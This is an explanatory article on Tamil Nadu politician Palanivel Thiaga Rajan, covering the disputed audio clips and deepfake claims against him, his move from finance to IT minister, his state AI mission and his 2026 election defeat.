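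Reality Defender judged the first clip partly by its missing words. It thought a voice converter might have failed to pronounce them, or someone might have removed them on purpose to make the clip seem real. A bad recording or heavy compression could also lose words, so this evidence is fairly weak.

The Force's specialists could not get reliable results from their tools in 36 per cent of the cases described in WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a brief on how to evaluate detection tools. They attributed this partly to low quality, heavy compression, background noise and a lack of varied training data. Some teams later updated their software to handle noisy audio better, but none appears to have published a new test of the first clip.

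### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a real recording can call it a fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and Rest of World suggested that Thiaga Rajan's case might be India's first high-profile example. Fact-checkers and journalists have cited his case since, usually alongside clearer examples. The Quint grouped it with a video of two women playing with coloured powder on a Delhi train. The metro company had suggested that the video might be a deepfake, but fact-checkers showed it was real.

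His case fits the term awkwardly. If the second clip is genuine, as it probably is, his specific denial of it was false, but he may have been telling the truth about the first. The term also implies that he gained something, which is not obvious. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, reported that most DMK members were convinced the voice was his, while many middle-class admirers supported him on social media and asked Stalin to keep him in the post.

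A case from Sudan suggests that such denials can persuade almost no one. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said a recording of him was AI-generated, but investigators established that it was real. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), only 1.9 per cent of the public responses accepted his explanation, and many people cited his reputation as a reason for distrust. Thiaga Rajan started with a much better reputation, at least outside his party.

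No court has decided whether the clips are genuine. A voter, Pranesh Rajamanickam, asked the Supreme Court to order a retired judge to lead an inquiry and the central government's forensic laboratory to examine the clips. The judges dismissed his petition as "absolutely bogus" on 7 August 2023, according to NDTV's *Supreme Court Rejects Plea Seeking Probe In Tamil Nadu Minister's Audio Clips* (2023). They called the recording "hearsay at best", did not take up the request for a forensic test and refused to examine why Stalin had changed a minister's portfolio. They were deciding whether the petition belonged in their court, and a genuine recording could be hearsay too.

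Both men could have pushed for an answer. Annamalai offered the full tape to a court and dared Stalin to sue him. Thiaga Rajan had written that a lawsuit would take months and give more publicity to lies. The political analyst Sumanth C. Raman told The Quint's *DMK Minister PTR Moved from Finance to IT* that Thiaga Rajan had filed neither a police complaint nor a defamation suit when he lost the finance ministry. His reasoning is plausible and consistent with how he says he has treated other attacks, but not suing also kept him from having to submit a voice sample. By contrast, South First reported that another DMK politician, the MP A. Raja, sent a legal notice to a YouTuber in April 2026 over clips that he called fabricated.

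### Why Stalin moved him

Stalin first spoke about the clips on 2 May, in his monthly YouTube programme. He said the minister had given two detailed explanations and that he did not want to give publicity to people engaged in "cheap politics". He did not say the clips were fake. T. K. S. Elangovan, a senior DMK figure, did, but he called the matter a "personal issue" for Thiaga Rajan to pursue in court, according to The Federal's *Audio clip leak*.

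Frontline had reported just before the broadcast that he would keep his post, but he lost it nine days after the broadcast. The official order, Tamil Nadu Government Gazette's *Ministers-Allocation of Subjects among Ministers-Orders* (2023), records new responsibilities for five ministers and gives no reasons. Thennarasu received finance, planning, human resources, pensions and statistics, and kept archaeology. Thiaga Rajan received only information technology and digital services. The Free Press Journal reported that neither Stalin nor the party had explained the changes, but Deccan Herald quoted Stalin at an event that day giving "administrative reasons", a vague phrase that is the only official explanation.

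Stalin had dropped the dairy minister, S. M. Nasar, two days earlier after weeks of milk shortages, and was bringing T. R. B. Rajaa into the cabinet to replace Thennarasu as industries minister. He therefore needed a new dairy minister and another post for Thennarasu, but that post did not have to be finance.

Most of the press linked the move to the clips. Raman called it a "big demotion" in ThePrint's *‘Big demotion’ for PTR?*, and Frontline wrote that Thiaga Rajan had been "cut to size". An unnamed analyst told The Quint that Stalin might simply have wanted a capable minister to strengthen the IT department. That may have influenced where Stalin sent him, but it hardly explains why he would remove a successful minister from finance, a much more powerful ministry.

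The most direct evidence for a link comes from unnamed DMK sources in South First's *PTR loses finance portfolio, gets IT, in MK Stalin reshuffle exercise* (2023). They said Stalin hesitated until the last minute, then gave way to pressure from a few people close to him. This fits his public change of course, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

The BJP posed a false choice when it argued that Stalin must either admit that Thiaga Rajan was incompetent or accept that the clips were true. A chief minister could move a colleague because the clips were embarrassing or because he believed the voice was real, and neither reason would prove the allegation about money. A senior DMK functionary told Frontline that Thiaga Rajan was too junior to know much and that even a genuine conversation would have been hearsay.

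Accounts of friction with colleagues are more numerous and go back further. Deccan Herald reported that senior ministers had complained to Stalin for months about his tight control of money. Frontline found that he lacked friends in the cabinet and that most senior officials did not speak kindly of him. He had relied on the support of one member of Stalin's family, which would have made criticism of the family especially damaging to him. In 2026 *Following poll defeat on home turf, PTR taking sabbatical from politics*, in The Statesman, quoted DMK insiders as saying that his inability to get along with other ministers had forced the move. They gave that account after the party had lost power and he had lost his seat, and it leaves out the clips.

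Some of the friction was about policy. Stalin had promised to abolish the contributory pension scheme, under which state employees pay towards their own pensions, but Thiaga Rajan told the assembly this was not feasible. The head of a teachers' association said in The Federal's *PTR loses finance portfolio* (2023) that employees felt betrayed, and hoped that Thennarasu would be more helpful. The state had about 750,000 government employees and teachers, many of them loyal DMK voters, and a national election was a year away.

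Stalin had lived with the complaints for months, so friction alone does not explain why he acted in May 2023. Most likely, Thiaga Rajan lost the family's protection because of the clips and had few allies in the cabinet to defend him. But this is an inference from the timing and from anonymous sources.

Thiaga Rajan did not protest. In a long message posted that morning, he called his two years in finance "the most fulfilling" of his life, thanked Stalin for both positions and described information technology as the world's leading industry for investment and new jobs. Raman expected the party to drop him from the cabinet within five or six months, but Thiaga Rajan stayed for three more years, until the DMK lost power.

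## What did he do as IT minister, and what is his position now?

The Department of Information Technology and Digital Services, which Thiaga Rajan ran from May 2023 to May 2026, writes software for the rest of the government and owns some of the state's IT parks. It works mostly through state-controlled companies and agencies. The Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency (TNeGA) builds digital services, including the dashboards the chief minister uses to follow each department's work. The Electronics Corporation of Tamil Nadu (ELCOT) buys computers for other departments, runs the state's data centre and has eight IT parks. Other bodies lay fibre-optic cable to villages, sell cable television to more than 1.4 million customers, teach Tamil online, train students and support technology start-ups, according to the department's *Policy Note 2025-2026* (2025).

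Some of this work helps determine who receives money from other departments. As IT minister, Thiaga Rajan was responsible for TNeGA, the agency that helped identify who qualified for a monthly payment to women. He had introduced the payment in his last budget. TNeGA compared government databases to find eligible women and exclude ineligible ones, then checked the eligible women's bank accounts. The scheme reached 11.4 million women, and 99.13 per cent of the payments went through. That is a good result for the banking side, but it doesn't show how many eligible women the checks left out.

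### Funds and powers

The state's best-known IT parks, the TIDEL parks, were outside Thiaga Rajan's ministry. The industries department controls them and the smaller Neo TIDEL parks, though ELCOT is a partner in the TIDEL parks with TIDCO, the state's industrial development corporation. Karunanidhi opened the first TIDEL Park in Chennai in 2000, and the Tamil Nadu Finance Department (2025) still presented it as one of his great achievements in the budget speech 25 years later. The government proposed five more TIDEL parks in the 2024-25 budget and expected them to create 13,000 jobs, according to The News Minute's *Tamil Nadu budget* (2024). The industries minister was T. R. B. Rajaa, Thiaga Rajan's successor at the DMK's IT Wing.

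Thiaga Rajan complained about this arrangement in the assembly on 21 April 2025, after Pon Jayaseelan, an AIADMK member, asked for a small IT park in Gudalur, about two hours' drive from Mysore. "We don't have the authority or funds," Thiaga Rajan replied, according to The News Minute's *TN Minister PTR denies request for IT park in Gudalur*, and he suggested asking those who did. The Week (2025) reported that he had described his department's problems earlier in the session, and that he said the division of the parks had lasted 20 years.

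The Speaker, M. Appavu, told him to be more positive and to take the matter up with Stalin. The Statesman's *TN minister laments lack of adequate funds for his IT department* treated the reply as thinly veiled criticism of the government. On another occasion, he told reporters that Tamil Nadu budgeted much less for IT than Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka did, according to DT Next's *Overall fund allocation to IT sector low in Tamil Nadu*.

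He was right that he controlled only a small part of the industry. Companies in ELCOT's eight parks exported services worth Rs 33,268 crore in 2024-25. Deccan Chronicle's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity* (2026) puts the state's IT exports at more than Rs 2.5 lakh crore (2.5 trillion rupees) a year, so the parks account for roughly an eighth of them.

But he overstated his lack of authority. His department's policy note for that year describes building IT parks in smaller cities as a key function of ELCOT, which was also putting up an office tower in Chennai for Rs 88 crore. He had also announced a new park on 3.6 acres at Perungudi, in Chennai, as DT Next's *Tamil Nadu IT Department to set up new IT Park in Perungudi* reported. So he could have built a park at Gudalur if he had had the money. It is harder to judge how short of money he was, because he gave no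 figure in the remarks that newspapers quoted.

### The AI mission and its budget

The budget for the Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission (TNAIM) was small. The government set up the mission on 9 October 2024 through the Tamil Nadu Information Technology and Digital Services Department's *G.O.(Ms).No.25* (2024). The idea probably came from Thiaga Rajan's predecessor, since the order attributes it to an announcement by the IT minister in the 2023-24 budget session, which ended before Thiaga Rajan took the post.

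Thennarasu, his successor as finance minister, announced the mission again in February 2024. By then its main purpose was to write guidelines for using AI in education, employment, industry, research and medicine. Professors and electronics industry executives would help, according to Sathyanarayana in *TN to leverage AI in various sectors, establish protocols*. TNeGA asked for the money a week after the budget speech and waited more than seven months for it.

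The order made TNeGA the implementing agency and gave the mission a much wider role. The mission was to promote research, train people, form partnerships, find problems in government that AI could solve, and build sample solutions. It was also to provide computing power to researchers and start-ups, share government data with them within data protection law, and write rules on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy.

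In a proposal attached to the order, TNeGA suggested using AI to predict disease outbreaks, plan budgets, detect fraud and gauge public opinion of policies. It also suggested predicting crime from past crime data, so police could concentrate on places at higher risk. This is risky because crime records partly reflect where the police have looked before, and a system trained on them may keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

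For all this the government approved Rs 13.93 crore over two years, about $1.7 million at the time.

| Purpose | Rs crore |
|---|---|
| Software developed with companies | 8.00 |
| Computing equipment and premises | 3.20 |
| Staff | 1.93 |
| Conference, workshops, hackathons and training | 0.80 |
| Total | 13.93 |

The first budget for the monthly payment to women was about 500 times as large. The mission did not get its software money in advance. TNeGA's governing council had to approve each project, ELCOT had to pay for it, and the government would refund ELCOT once the project was complete. The equipment budget, excluding premises, was about $300,000, roughly the price of one high-end AI server. That was enough for the state to adapt models that others had built, but not to train a large one.

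The mission started slowly. The 2025-26 policy note repeats the order's tasks almost word for word and says that TNeGA will talk to other departments to find uses for AI. It describes no finished application from the mission.

### What he said about AI

Thiaga Rajan gave a fuller account at a start-up summit in Coimbatore in October 2025, almost exactly a year after the order. He said the mission had three principles: the government should adopt AI itself, bring its data and computing power together on one platform, and let start-ups build on that platform.

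TNeGA's parent department had held workshops with all 55 government departments and identified 55 possible uses for AI. Fifteen had reached the pilot stage, according to DT Next's *Tamil Nadu to launch AI open data platform for startups, says PTR* (2025). The Federal's *Tamil Nadu IT Minister PTR unveils AI roadmap, outlines 3 core principles* described the same 15 only as showing strong potential in education, health and road safety.

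He named several tools already in use. One phone app screens for cataracts and another for mouth diseases. Schools and government offices were taking attendance by facial recognition, and officials had an AI assistant for documents. New pilots included chatbots and government services over WhatsApp. Some of these tools may be older than the mission, because TNeGA already had an AI team when the order came. Neither newspaper reported how accurate the health apps were.

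His most ambitious plan was to open government data to start-ups. Officials were cleaning and standardising more than 100 datasets on subjects such as farming, education and traffic so that companies could train and test AI models on anonymised versions. He said start-ups could not get such large amounts of data anywhere else, and he credited the idea to Uniphore, an Indian AI company.

The plan depended on a long effort to combine the state's welfare records. He said the government had processed more than 800 million records and linked data from 370 of its 530 benefit schemes. DT Next reported that the resulting database covered 4.4 million people. That is probably an error or a count of something narrower, since the monthly payment alone went to 11.4 million women.

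He promised that nobody would be able to identify a person or household from the published data. This is difficult to guarantee because, even with names removed, a person's village, age, caste and combination of benefits may together identify a single household. The risk grows as the government links more schemes. Neither newspaper reported what safeguards he had in mind.

He presented AI mainly as a way to meet the public's demand for faster and better services. He said governments everywhere faced "enormous pressure to deliver" and that AI could help if used responsibly. He had warned how convincing deepfakes had become during the 2023 dispute over the recordings, but newspaper accounts of the Coimbatore speech include nothing on deepfakes, regulation or jobs that AI might replace. His three principles also left out the guidelines that had been the mission's main purpose in the 2024 budget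 speech.

He also wanted the Union government to put an AI centre of excellence in Tamil Nadu, and said the state was introducing its own AI syllabus from Class 6 (about age 11).

### What he left to his successor

By May 2026 the mission was running pilots, but there was no sign that the open data platform had started. The Union centre had probably not been set up either, since in August the new state government was proposing that ELCOT create its own AI centre.

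It is also unclear what became of two policies he promised in July 2024, one on AI and one on deep tech (businesses built on new science or engineering). He said then that both would appear soon and that he was considering a deep tech fund, according to The Hindu's *State to unveil AI, Deep Tech policy, look at Deep Tech Fund*.

He did get the government to adopt a policy for animation, visual effects and gaming. It was a draft in the 2025-26 policy note, and the government had released it by March 2026, according to CSIS's *Tamil Nadu releases their Animation, Visual Effects, Gaming, Comics and Extended Reality* (2026). The policy aims for about 200,000 jobs and a fifth of India's market in these industries, but it came out only weeks before the election.

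The department made more visible progress on rural broadband. By 13 August 2026, 12,152 of the 12,525 village councils in the programme had a working connection. That count comes from three months after he left, but most of the connections probably date from his time or earlier.

His successor is R. Kumar of the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), which the film star C. Joseph Vijay led to power in May 2026. Kumar trained as a civil engineer and founded a company that makes prefabricated concrete structures. Vijay added artificial intelligence to the ministry's title, as the TVK had promised in its manifesto, according to The Week's *After Kerala, Tamil Nadu also gets minister of AI* (2026).

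In August Kumar announced plans to extend TNAIM to quantum technology, gaming and deep tech. DT Next (2026) reported that he would also turn it into a not-for-profit company responsible for AI governance, training, research and a large language model for Tamil. A second company, Tamil Nadu AI Vision, would sell computing services and buy stakes in AI projects, giving the state a way to earn money from AI that TNAIM lacked under Thiaga Rajan. TIDCO would also take part in the wider programme, so the plan partly addresses the division between IT and industries that Thiaga Rajan had complained about.

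The Tamil model was still at an early stage. Pradeep Yadav, the department's most senior official, said in late May that the state was exploring such models and working towards Tamil-language tools and datasets (Shivakumar 2026, *Excl*).

Kumar's policy note goes further on citizens' rights than Thiaga Rajan's three principles did. According to Deccan Chronicle, people affected by a government decision that involved AI will have the right to know that AI was used, to receive a written explanation in Tamil or English, and to ask a human official to review the decision. These were still commitments in August, and their value will depend on whether departments admit to using AI.

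### The 2026 election

Thiaga Rajan lost Madurai Central to the TVK's Madhar Badhurudeen by 44,286 votes to 63,414. He won 29.80 per cent of the vote and Badhurudeen won 42.68 per cent, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026). The AIADMK's candidate came third with 22.57 per cent. Thiaga Rajan had won almost half the vote in 2021, so his share fell by about 20 percentage points in five years.

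The DMK lost power in the state, and Stalin lost his own seat, Kolathur (Mathrubhumi, 2026). Thiaga Rajan lost amid this much larger defeat, so his personal record was probably not the deciding factor.

In a four-page note on 18 May, he wrote that he "had not imagined losing the election". He said nobody could go more than 500 metres in his constituency without finding evidence of his work. He blamed anti-incumbency, the tendency of voters to turn against whoever is in office, and said the wave that defeated him had nothing to do with caste, religion or money. His party's alliance had won the seat five times in a row, he wrote, and was bound to suffer for it eventually. In 2016 he had given himself ten years to change the city, and that time was also up.

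His explanation is plausible but incomplete. Voters who were merely tired of the DMK could have returned to the AIADMK, which had been out of office for five years, but in Madurai Central most evidently did not. The TVK must have had an appeal of its own. Thiaga Rajan admitted that he had never seen a scenario in which it would reach 35 per cent of the vote.

Moorthi, another former DMK minister, told supporters in June that the party was in this state because its own families had voted as their grandchildren told them to, as மாயவன், நந்தகுமார் and பாலாஜி reported for the Tamil magazine Vikatan. If young people did persuade their elders, the DMK lost households it had counted on, which could explain why a safe seat fell so quickly. However, this was a complaint from a politician on the losing side, not a study of the voting.

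Thiaga Rajan also wrote that he was proud not to have paid for votes, even though he lost, and glad that the winner had not paid either. He alleged that another candidate had paid Rs 1,000 a vote. The News Minute reported the allegation but gave no evidence for it.

### Since the defeat

When he entered politics, he had said he would leave after ten years, at 60. In the note, he said he had stood again because too many of his projects were unfinished. He now planned to spend a few weeks away from public life to give talks, improve his health and work on a book under contract with HarperCollins.

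DT Next (2026) reported that he expected to be out of elected office "at least until the next election" and promised to return "recharged and refreshed". The next state election is due in 2031, when he will be about 65. He also advised Vijay's government to use its clean slate for bold reform and resist inertia.

His standing in the DMK is uncertain. Party insiders were complaining about him soon after the defeat. Stalin, who had kept him in the cabinet until then, still leads the party but no longer sits in the assembly.

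The latest news of him dates from 1 November 2026, more than five months after he announced his short break. Dinamani's *PTR மதுரைக்கு வந்திருக்கிறாரா?* (2026) reports in its headline that Nirmal Kumar, a minister in the new government, asked whether Thiaga Rajan had come to Madurai. The question sounds like a jibe about his absence from the city, but because it comes from an opponent, it is weak evidence of where he has been.
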